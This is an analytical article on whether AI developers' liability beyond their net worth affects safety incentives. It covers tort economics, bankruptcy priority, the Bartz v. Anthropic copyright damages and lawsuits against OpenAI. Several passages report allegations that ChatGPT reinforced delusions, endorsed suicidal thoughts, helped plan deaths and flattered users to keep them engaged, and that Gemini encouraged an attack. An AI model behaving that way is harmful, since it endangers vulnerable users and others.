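# AI Developer Liability Larger Than the Company's Value, and Its Effect on Safety Incentives

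## Can a company be held liable for more than it is worth?

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can owe more in damages than it owns. Damages are the money a court orders a losing defendant to pay the people it has wronged. Courts usually base the amount on the victims' losses, and some statutes fix it in advance. Neither method limits damages to what the defendant has, so a court can order a firm with ten million dollars to pay a billion. A company's exposure is the total a court could order it to pay if it lost.

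Liability gives AI companies a financial reason to be careful about safety, but that reason may weaken once they could owe more than they can pay. Most of the large claims against AI developers have arisen in the United States, so American law matters most.

### What liability is for

Claims for injury mostly fall under tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says tort law has at least three purposes: to compensate the injured, to deter harmful conduct and to punish wrongdoers.

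Economists see deterrence as the most important purpose of liability. Before insurance markets grew in the later nineteenth century, accident victims often had no other source of compensation. The legal economist Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, argues that private and social insurance could now compensate victims about as well as lawsuits do. On this view, the liability system's real purpose today, if it has one, is to give people a motive to reduce risk. The argument holds only to the extent that victims have insurance, but it sets the test that economists apply, which is whether the threat of paying changes what the injurer does beforehand.

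Shavell uses a small example to show how a company can be held liable for more than it is worth. An accident would cause a loss of 100, and the injurer can choose how much to spend on preventing it. The expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability.

| Care taken | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Expected loss plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
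| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and lowers the expected loss by 5, whereas high care costs another 3 and lowers the loss by only 2 more. An injurer who never has to pay for accidents will take no care, since care costs money and brings it no benefit. If the injurer must pay for every accident, its expected cost is the total in the last column, so it chooses moderate care out of self-interest.

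In symbols, if *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm, society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible, and full liability makes the injurer pay that same sum. The injurer then has reason to take only those precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Some risk remains, which in the example is one chance in ten. The result depends on the injurer paying all of *h*, which cannot happen when the harm exceeds the injurer's means.

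### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts require moderate care in Shavell's example. An injurer who takes no care can expect to pay 15 in damages. One who takes moderate care spends 3 and owes nothing, and high care would only cost more. So negligence also leads to moderate care, provided the courts have set the standard correctly.

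That proviso is hard for a court to meet. Under strict liability, a court need only measure the harm and establish who caused it, but under negligence it must also find out what the company did and judge which precautions were worth their cost. A company has no motive under negligence to take precautions that a court will never examine. Shavell sees a particular difficulty in research and design, where a firm may decline to investigate a danger because the investigation would create evidence that the firm could have done something about it.

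The two rules also differ in their effect on how much of a risky activity people do. Care level means how carefully someone carries out an activity, and activity level means how much of it they do. For a driver, care includes slowing down on bends, and activity level is the number of miles driven. For an AI developer, care would include testing a model for dangerous capabilities and building in safeguards against misuse, and activity level would be how many models it releases and to how many people.

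In Shavell's extended example, each round of the activity, done with moderate care, costs 3 in precautions and causes an expected loss of 10. The injurer gains 40 from the first round, 20 from the second, 9 from the third and 2 from the fourth. Two rounds are best, because the third would gain 9 at a total cost of 13. A strictly liable injurer bears both costs, so it stops at two. Under negligence, a careful injurer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it weighs the gain of 9 against only the 3 in precautions and goes on to a third round. This excess matters much more for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully than for ones like mowing lawns.

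Negligence is the dominant rule, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*; courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. AI developers already owe the general duty of reasonable care. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a court could conceivably class the development of the most capable AI systems as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability, though courts are slow to add activities to that category. Product liability law, which mixes strict and negligence-like standards and varies by state, would apply if courts treated AI systems as products. When that paper was written, the few courts that had considered software had mostly said it was not a product unless it came inside a physical one.

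### Why the owners do not make up the difference

When a company cannot pay a judgment in full, its shareholders do not normally have to pay the rest. Under limited liability, they can lose only what they invested. If a company injures thousands of people, someone who holds $1,000 of its shares can lose that $1,000, but not their other assets, such as a house.

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) observed that limited liability had been the prevailing rule for corporate torts for more than a century. It also noted that the rule is generally acknowledged to encourage excessive risk-taking, because a corporation can avoid the full cost of what it does. The conventional defence is that companies could not raise capital efficiently without limited liability. *Against Limited Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026)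 calls for a federal statute that would replace it with liability for those who control a company, and describes limited liability as a necessary evil that is "no longer necessary".

Since injured people cannot collect from the owners, they must look to the company's own property, which other creditors also have claims on. A secured lender has a claim on particular property, the collateral, in case the borrower fails to repay. In a bankruptcy, that lender receives the collateral or the money from its sale, up to the amount of the debt. The U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* sets the order for distributing what remains in a liquidation, in which a trustee sells the company's assets and closes it. Certain priority claims come first, including a capped amount of employees' wages. Ordinary unsecured creditors come next, usually including people with injury claims as well as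 unpaid suppliers. After them come creditors who filed late without a good excuse, then fines and punitive damages (to the extent that they exceed the claimant's actual financial loss), then interest. Anything left goes back to the company, and through it to the owners. If the money runs out partway through a rank, everyone in that rank receives the same fraction of what they are owed.

Fines and punitive damages rank low in priority, which may matter for claims under statutes that set damages without regard to actual loss. If a court treated part of such an award as a penalty, that part could rank behind the claims of ordinary creditors.

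The usual reason for paying a bank with collateral before someone the company has injured is that the bank bargained for its position. Without collateral, it would have charged more interest or perhaps not lent at all, and bankruptcy law generally tries to honour rights that people held before the bankruptcy began. The injured person had no chance to bargain. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, describe tort victims as among the clearest examples of "non-adjusting creditors", meaning creditors who cannot charge more for a risk or refuse to bear it.

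Critics, the best known of whom are the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, reply that some of the bank's cheap credit comes at the victims' expense, because the company and the lender can agree to rank the lender first and leave the added risk to people who had no part in the deal. Buccola and Macey (2021) add in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem* that this ranking encourages companies to rely too heavily on secured debt and to give less weight to the interests of people they might harm.

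Many scholars would therefore rank victims ahead of other creditors in insolvency, though Buccola and Macey found that the idea had produced no legislation. The main objection is that lenders would charge more or lend less. However, maritime law has long ranked involuntary creditors above secured ones, and *A Sea Change in Creditor Priorities*, a law review article, argues that this experience undermines the objection. Spain also gives tort victims a priority in insolvency. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep secured lenders first by default but consider giving victims priority where insurance does not protect them.

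### What a claim is larger than

The statement that a claim exceeds what a company is worth can mean several different things, because a company has more than one size.

A company's cash is the money it has on hand. Its net assets are what would be left if it sold everything it owns and paid all its debts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) calls this shareholders' equity or net worth. Firm value, the market value of the owners' stake, is what investors would pay for all the shares. It reflects the profits they expect in future, so for a young and promising company it can be many times net assets.

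A hypothetical AI developer has $100 million of assets: $40 million in cash, computers worth $50 million and $10 million due from customers. It owes $30 million to a bank, secured on the computers, and $10 million to suppliers, so its net assets are $60 million. Because investors expect it to grow, they value the owners' stake at $500 million. Here is how three possible court judgments compare with those figures.

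| Judgment | Cash ($40m) | Net assets ($60m) | Firm value ($500m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | larger | smaller | smaller |
| $80m | larger | larger | smaller |
| $600m | larger | larger | larger |

The company does not have enough cash to pay a $50 million judgment today, but it could probably borrow the difference. An $80 million judgment would leave it owing more than it owns on paper, but it could survive by selling new shares, since investors who thought the business worth $500 million without the judgment should still think it worth about $420 million with it. The existing owners would end up with a smaller share of a less valuable company. If the judgment were $600 million, the company could not raise money this way, because nobody would invest new money that would go to the claimants.

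Firm value is the least reliable of these measures because it depends on investors' expectations. A lawsuit that threatens the company's main product could reduce that value by much more than the damages at stake.

### Exposure, expected payment and what claimants can collect

The size of the claim can also be measured in more than one way. Suppose the invented company faces the $600 million claim and has a 10% chance of losing. Its exposure is $600 million, but its expected payment is 10% of that, or $60 million, ignoring the limit on what it can pay. Shavell explains an expected payment as the average someone would pay if they faced the same gamble many times. A real estimate would also have to include the smaller sums for which the case might settle.

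If the claimants won and the company closed, and its assets fetched their full $100 million, the bank would take the $30 million it is owed from the sale of the computers. The claimants and the suppliers, who are owed $610 million together, would share the remaining $70 million. Leaving aside priority claims and the costs of the bankruptcy, the claimants would receive about $69 million, or 11.5 cents on the dollar. If the company had earlier borrowed another $20 million against the computers and spent it, the claimants would receive about $49 million.

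A buyer might instead take over the whole business and keep it running. At the price implied by the investors' valuation, $540 million including the debts, the same claimants would collect around $502 million. The amount they recover from the same judgment can therefore vary widely, depending mostly on whether the business is still worth running after the verdict.

So the same lawsuit can be valued at $600 million, $60 million or $69 million, depending on what is being measured. The exposure is a poor guide to what the company should expect to pay, and neither figure measures what the victims would get.

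### Two routes to a ruinous claim

An AI developer can face liability on this scale through statutory damages if a court multiplies them across the enormous number of works copied to train a model. Statutory damages are a sum per work or per violation, set within a range fixed by law, that the defendant owes without proof of actual loss. Liability this large can also come from harming very many people, as in van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical case of a computer worm that escapes during a company's own tests and damages millions of machines.

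Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a financial motive to take proper care against harms so large that the damages would exceed its capitalization. One might expect the prospect of ruin to make managers cautious, but a company might also respond by moving its assets out of reach, which would protect only its owners. It is therefore unclear whether liability beyond what a developer can pay makes the developer safer.

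## How do damages per copied work reach tens of billions of dollars?

In the United States, a company that deliberately infringes the copyright in a book can owe the owner up to $150,000, even if the owner cannot show any loss. Training a language model may involve copying hundreds of thousands of books. If their owners sue together, the developer could owe up to that amount for each book. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors filed in 2024 against the developer of the Claude models, the potential total was about $72 billion.

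### The price of one work

A copyright owner who wins in court can choose statutory damages instead of actual damages, which cover the owner's loss and any further profit the infringer made from the copying. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025) sets the range of statutory damages according to what the infringer knew.

| Type of infringement | Minimum per work | Maximum per work |
|---|---|---|
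| Innocent (no reason to suspect infringement) | $200 | $30,000 |
| Ordinary | $750 | $30,000 |
| Wilful | $750 | $150,000 |

The owner has to prove wilfulness, which courts generally take to mean that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. The infringer has to prove innocence. A jury then picks a figure within the range and may consider the owner's actual loss and the need to deter others.

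Courts award statutory damages for each work infringed, however many times it was copied. A company that copies ten novels owes ten awards, whether it copied each novel once or a thousand times. An anthology generally counts as a single work. The per-work rule matters a great deal for AI because training involves copying the same text many times. Anthropic said it could not practically estimate how many times it had copied each book, but statutory damages do not depend on that number.

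A book is copyrighted as soon as it is written, but the copyright owner can claim statutory damages only if the book was registered with the U.S. Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Otherwise, the owner has to prove actual damages, which for a single pirated book may be little more than the price of a copy.

Congress last raised these amounts in 1999, long before developers trained language models on large collections of books. The 1976 committee report on the statute shows how damages multiply by the number of works, using the example of a defendant who infringed three. A court must waive statutory damages for a nonprofit library or school that reasonably believed the law allowed its copying. A commercial AI developer with the same belief gets no such waiver, though the belief may help it argue for a low award.

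Juries and judges often award amounts near the bottom of the range. Sprigman (2024) examined 277 statutory awards from January 2009 to May 2020. The most common was the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, and more than half were below $6,000, although awards covered the whole range. These figures are only a rough guide to what a jury would do with hundreds of thousands of works at once.

### Training on books and keeping pirated copies

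In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files from three online collections of pirated books: about five million from Library Genesis (LibGen), two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) and 196,640 from Books3. Starting in 2024, it also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic's defence was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. In the *Order on Fair Use* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors separately to each of Anthropic's uses of the books.

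Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He compared it to a person reading books and then writing something new, and considered it highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the originals. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude ever gave users copies of their books, and he wrote that it would have been a different case if they had. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for.

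Judge Alsup ruled that building a permanent library out of pirated files was not fair use. Anthropic argued that the downloads were only a step towards training, but it had kept the files even after deciding never to train on some of them. Alsup treated the library as a separate use, in which each pirated copy displaced a sale. Buying the same books later would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages. He left the damages and the question of wilfulness for trial.

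Under this ruling, a developer that had bought every book and trained the same model would have owed nothing. Anthropic's liability came from how it acquired the books and was unrelated to how the model behaved.

The court record also gives some evidence that legal risk changed Anthropic's conduct. Staff had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024, six months before the authors sued, the company hired a former Google book-scanning executive to find another source. Its models suffered a "performance hit" when it stopped using the pirated books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), and it looked for books to buy partly to recover from that. But it kept the pirated files, and by then it could not undo the downloads.

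### From seven million files to 482,460 books

Three authors suing for their own books could not have threatened Anthropic's survival. In July 2025, Alsup certified a class action, which let them sue on behalf of other owners too. His definition of the class excluded most of the files:

- Each work could bring only one recovery, however many copies Anthropic had. It held five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. Neither side had systematically counted the duplicates, but Anthropic's lawyers used a figure of five million distinct works.
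- The owner had to have registered the book in time to claim statutory damages. Owners who could claim only actual damages might have wanted to run the case differently, and leaving them out avoided that conflict.
- The registration also had to date from within five years of publication, because the law then presumes that the copyright is valid and nobody has to prove it book by book.
- The book needed an ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition, or Amazon's equivalent, so that the lawyers could match it to a registration.

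Alsup left out Books3 because many of its filenames did not reliably identify the book. He left out the scanned books because he had already found that scanning them and training on them were fair use.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that the final list had 482,460 works. That is about 7% of the number of files. The table multiplies both the number of works and the number of files by the possible awards.

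| Award per work | 482,460 listed books | 7 million files |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $96 million | $1.4 billion |
| $750 | $362 million | $5.25 billion |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | $210 billion |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | $1.05 trillion |

The trillion-dollar figure was never a realistic estimate of liability, because it includes duplicates and unregistered books, which don't each qualify for an award. Even so, Anthropic itself warned the court that damages could reach $750 billion, or $150,000 for each of five million books.

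The class definition fixed the number of books, but total damages could still vary 200-fold between the ordinary minimum and the maximum for wilful infringement. According to the fair-use ruling, the co-founder who downloaded the libraries knew they were pirated, so a finding of wilfulness was a serious possibility. That finding would have raised the maximum award per book, but the jury could still have awarded far less. More than half of the awards in Sprigman's data were below $6,000 per work, and at $6,000 per book the total would have been $2.9 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a jury could decide the amount.

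Owners outside the class could still sue on their own. The owner of a registered book that appeared only in Books3 could seek statutory damages, and the owner of an unregistered book could register it and then seek actual damages. But few people would pay for a federal lawsuit over one book, so the class definition determined most of the practical exposure.

### Where fair use stands at the end of 2026

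Other developers' exposure depends on whether courts follow Alsup. If a court rules that training itself infringes copyright, even a developer that bought all its books is liable. If a court treats downloading pirated books as part of training, and rules that training is fair use, the claim that made the potential damages in *Bartz* so large fails.

A second judge in the same district took that latter approach within days of Alsup's ruling. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, he treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of its effort to train models, and found fair use. The decision bound only thirteen authors, and Bricker Graydon's *Anthropic AI*, a law firm's article, explains that Meta won because those authors failed to build a record showing harm to the market for their books. Other authors with better evidence might win.

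The first appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points in court decisions, to build a competing legal search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that this was infringement, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in pending generative AI cases almost immediately.

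Copyright owners see the decision as a warning to generative AI defendants, as Madigan (2026) argues for a group that represents them in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance considers it a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The outcome hardly mattered to ROSS, which had shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026). Even in a case over 2,243 headnotes, then, the cost of a copyright suit can put a small developer out of business long before a court awards any damages.

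The largest pending test is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, which includes suits by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and he has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and experts, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. In one of them, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) challenges Alsup's treatment of pirated books. He argues that getting training material from a disreputable source is not a separate use and matters only for deciding whether the copying harmed the market.

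What counts as market harm is also in dispute. The plaintiffs argue for market dilution, the theory that AI-written books can harm authors by flooding the market, even if none copies a particular book. Alsup rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would create competition for authors. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, also opposes the theory and warns that courts would apply it well beyond AI. If Stein accepts the theory, the number of works that could support a claim would no longer depend on which ones a developer pirated.

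### Other laws that charge by the item

Copyright law also sets separate statutory damages for removing information such as an author's name, a title or a licence notice. The owner must show that the defendant removed it intentionally and had reason to know that this would help or hide infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Courts have generally not required registration for these claims, which could therefore cover many works that the *Bartz* class left out. If a developer had removed this information from seven million files, and a court counted each file as a violation, the minimum would be $17.5 billion.

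Programmers used this law in 2022 when they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. They assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one piece of code without the required notices, counted three violations per user, and calculated damages of $9 billion. In 2024 the judge dismissed that part of the case because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced code identical to theirs, and they appealed.

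Courts have disagreed about other claims of this kind. In 2024, a New York judge dismissed a suit by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI because the site had shown no concrete injury, while another judge on the same court let part of a similar suit by The Intercept proceed. In *Kadrey*, the claim failed because the judge had found that the training was fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal.

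Biometric privacy law raises the same counting problem. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or measurements of a person's face, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. The law can apply to AI developers that build facial recognition systems from photographs. Clearview AI, which collected billions of images from the internet, faced a class action under it.

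In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company commits a new violation every time it scans the same person. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, had employees scan their fingerprints to use its computers. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The court acknowledged the concern about such sums and suggested that the legislature address it.

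The legislature did so in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one recovery. Suppose a developer negligently extracts face measurements from ten photographs of each of 100,000 Illinois residents. Damages would now be $100 million, instead of the $1 billion that would result from counting every photograph. The change works much like copyright's rule of one award per work. A system trained on millions of people's faces could still lead to a claim in the billions.

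### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and courts have read this as a limit on extreme awards. The leading case is *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1919. A railway had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and each won $75 under an Arkansas statute, more than a hundred times her loss. The Court upheld the awards, reasoning that a legislature may set a penalty in the public interest and need not match it to the victim's loss. An award is unconstitutional only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

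Two music file-sharing cases show how much this test allows. Jammie Thomas-Rasset shared 24 songs, and three juries awarded the record companies $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million. The trial judge thought $54,000 was the most the Constitution allowed. In 2012 the Eighth Circuit disagreed and restored the first award of $222,000, or $9,250 per song. In 2013 the First Circuit upheld an award of $675,000 against Joel Tenenbaum for 30 songs, or $22,500 per song. Both courts declined to use the stricter tests that apply to punitive damages.

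At those rates, Anthropic would have owed $4.5 billion or $10.9 billion for the books in *Bartz*. Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum were individuals who made no money from sharing songs, so a company that copied books for commercial use would have had difficulty arguing that the same amount per work was too high. It would have had a better argument that the total was too high, because the Eighth Circuit had said that the total also matters and that a jury might reasonably choose a lower amount per song in a case about a thousand songs.

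The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court that heard *Bartz*, held in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) that a total award can be unconstitutional even when the amount for each violation is acceptable. ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 automated calls that broke a federal law with a minimum penalty of $500 per call, for a total of $925 million. The trial judge had thought only the penalty per call could raise a constitutional problem. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutional. It expected totals to be unconstitutional only in extreme cases, where they were far out of proportion to the offence and went well beyond what deterrence required. Relevant factors include how culpable the defendant was, how serious the violations were and what courts had awarded in similar cases.

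*Wakefield* makes it unlikely that a $72 billion award against Anthropic would have been upheld, but it gives no formula for setting a lower amount. A defendant would also have to lose at trial before learning how much of the award a court would strike down. When Anthropic argued against certifying the class because damages could be ruinous, Alsup replied that Ninth Circuit precedent barred him from considering the size of the liability at that stage.

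The uncertainty affects claimants as well. In 2026, some authors objected that the *Bartz* settlement was too small compared with the statutory maximum. Lawyers for the class answered in their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) by quoting the judge in an earlier biometric privacy case against Facebook, who had warned that a multibillion-dollar verdict "could create its own major risk for the class".

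### Does the total still match the harm?

Fixed damages exist because copyright owners often cannot prove what they lost. An author may not know who copied a book, how many sales were lost, or what a licence would have been worth. Many infringers also escape detection, so if the only penalty for piracy were the price of the book, a company would lose nothing by pirating first and paying only if caught. The 1976 committee report defended a minimum award partly because it would preserve deterrence.

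Suppose a book costs $20 and copyright owners catch one pirate in 40. If each pirate who is caught pays $800, piracy costs an average of $20 per book, the same as buying it. On those assumptions, the $750 minimum is about right. The same reasoning would justify $150,000 only if owners caught one pirate in 7,500.

Multiplying damages by the number of works can be reasonable, since a company that pirates 482,460 books does more harm than one that pirates a single book. The flaw is in multiplying the $750 minimum. That minimum exists partly because nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20, but a class action already solves that problem because the owners share the lawyers. Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement* reports that Anthropic's lawyers made a version of this point when they opposed the class, saying that statutory damages already make each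 individual case worth bringing. On this view, the class action and the minimum award solve the same problem, so using both makes the defendant pay too much.

Alsup answered that without a class action there would probably be no suit at all, so a company could escape liability by infringing on a large enough scale. He seems right that individual suits would have left most of the copying unpunished. That justifies allowing a class action, but it doesn't show that $150,000 per book, or even $750, is the right amount to award in one. At $20 a book, the listed works would have cost about $9.6 million. The minimum award is about 38 times that, and the maximum is 7,500 times.

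A jury can limit the damages by staying near the minimum for each work, and a judge can strike down an extreme total. The developer still cannot predict the sum, and testing its models more carefully would not reduce it, because the amount depends on what the developer copied. These damages could also leave less money for people injured by the developer's systems, because copyright owners with an ordinary judgment would rank alongside injury victims in a bankruptcy. If a developer with $40 billion of unsecured assets owed injured people $10 billion, they could collect all of it. If it also owed $70 billion for copied books, they would collect half.

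## How large could claims for injuries caused by AI systems become?

Unlike copyright damages, damages for injuries depend on what a developer's systems do to people, so safety work can reduce them. The injury claims that private individuals have filed so far probably total far less than the $72 billion at stake in *Bartz*. The penalties that state governments seek could in theory reach that level, and a single catastrophe could cause losses many times larger.

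### Suits over suicides, delusions and violence

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, helped him plan his death. They are suing for wrongful death (which compensates relatives for their loss), strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

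Victims and families filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in such cases, raised the possibility of a mass tort (many injury claims over the same product) in its *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

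Other suits concern violence against third parties. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid belief that she was a threat. Edelson (2026), the law firm that brought the case, calls it the first wrongful death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The widow of a man who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that a father is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life.

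By October 2026 OpenAI faced around 80 injury suits and state enforcement actions in the United States, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). If all 80 were death cases and each led to a $10 million award, the total would be $800 million, about half of what Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*. Reaching $72 billion would take 7,200 such awards.

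A product with hundreds of millions of users could face that many claims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week. Most of them were presumably in distress for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But there are enough possible claimants that total liability depends mainly on how often courts would blame the chatbot.

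### When each user may count as a violation

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's planned safety evaluation from months to about a week, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit brings claims under consumer protection law and for negligence, strict product liability, fraud and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety).

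In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida is asking the court to stop the disputed practices and award civil penalties, treble damages and punitive damages (OpenClassActions, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September 2026 (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The state then requested a temporary injunction, which was still under deliberation according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

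On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits in their own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states also object to its use of children's data and to chatbots that flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them engaged. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that the company wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

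Unlike the plaintiffs in the private suits, a state suing under consumer protection statutes does not have to prove that any particular consumer suffered harm, as The Innovation Attorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. If the state shows unfair or deceptive conduct, it can ask for a penalty for each violation. The statute that the Florida Attorney General invokes allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

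The size of a claim then depends largely on what a court counts as one violation. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands of children under 13. The numbers in this table are invented to fit that description.

| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement or statement | 100 | $1 million |
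| Each child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user | 2 million | $20 billion |
| Each conversation | 200 million | $2 trillion |

Florida's attorney general has said that penalties could run to billions of dollars, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Reaching that total would require counting violations by something like the number of users. Some states seek more per violation, such as Iowa, which sought up to $40,000 in a case over drivers' data, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

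Judges do not have to impose the maximum penalty. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge charged the company $1,250 for each piece of misleading marketing, half of what the law allowed. The penalty came to $302 million after an appeal in 2022. The Constitution also limits such penalties, so the last row of the table is no more realistic than the trillion-dollar figure in *Bartz*.

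A legislature can cap the total from per-violation penalties. Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect in July 2027, sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation but limits the total to $500,000 per operator, or to actual damages if those are higher. The limit applies only to violations of that act.

Meta's August 2026 settlement is probably a better guide to what states can collect. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolve claims by nearly every state (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The claims against OpenAI are similar, though far fewer states have sued it so far.

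### What companies have paid for mass harm

Larger payments than Meta's are rare, and companies have usually made them over many years.

| Case | Approximate amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement with 46 states, 1998 | $206 billion over the first 25 years | The largest US cigarette makers |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | $65 billion, including the clean-up | BP |
| Opioid settlements, mostly since 2021 | More than $50 billion, much of it over 18 years | Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies |

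These sums do not track the number of deaths, because they depend heavily on which losses the law recognises. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year when the cigarette makers settled with the states for about $8 billion a year, or around $20,000 per death. The settlement reimbursed states for treating sick smokers. Smokers could still sue, but few won much. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people but cost BP $65 billion, because the oil also ruined coastlines and businesses, and federal law made BP pay for both.

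### The arithmetic of a catastrophe

US agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation has recently used about that amount.

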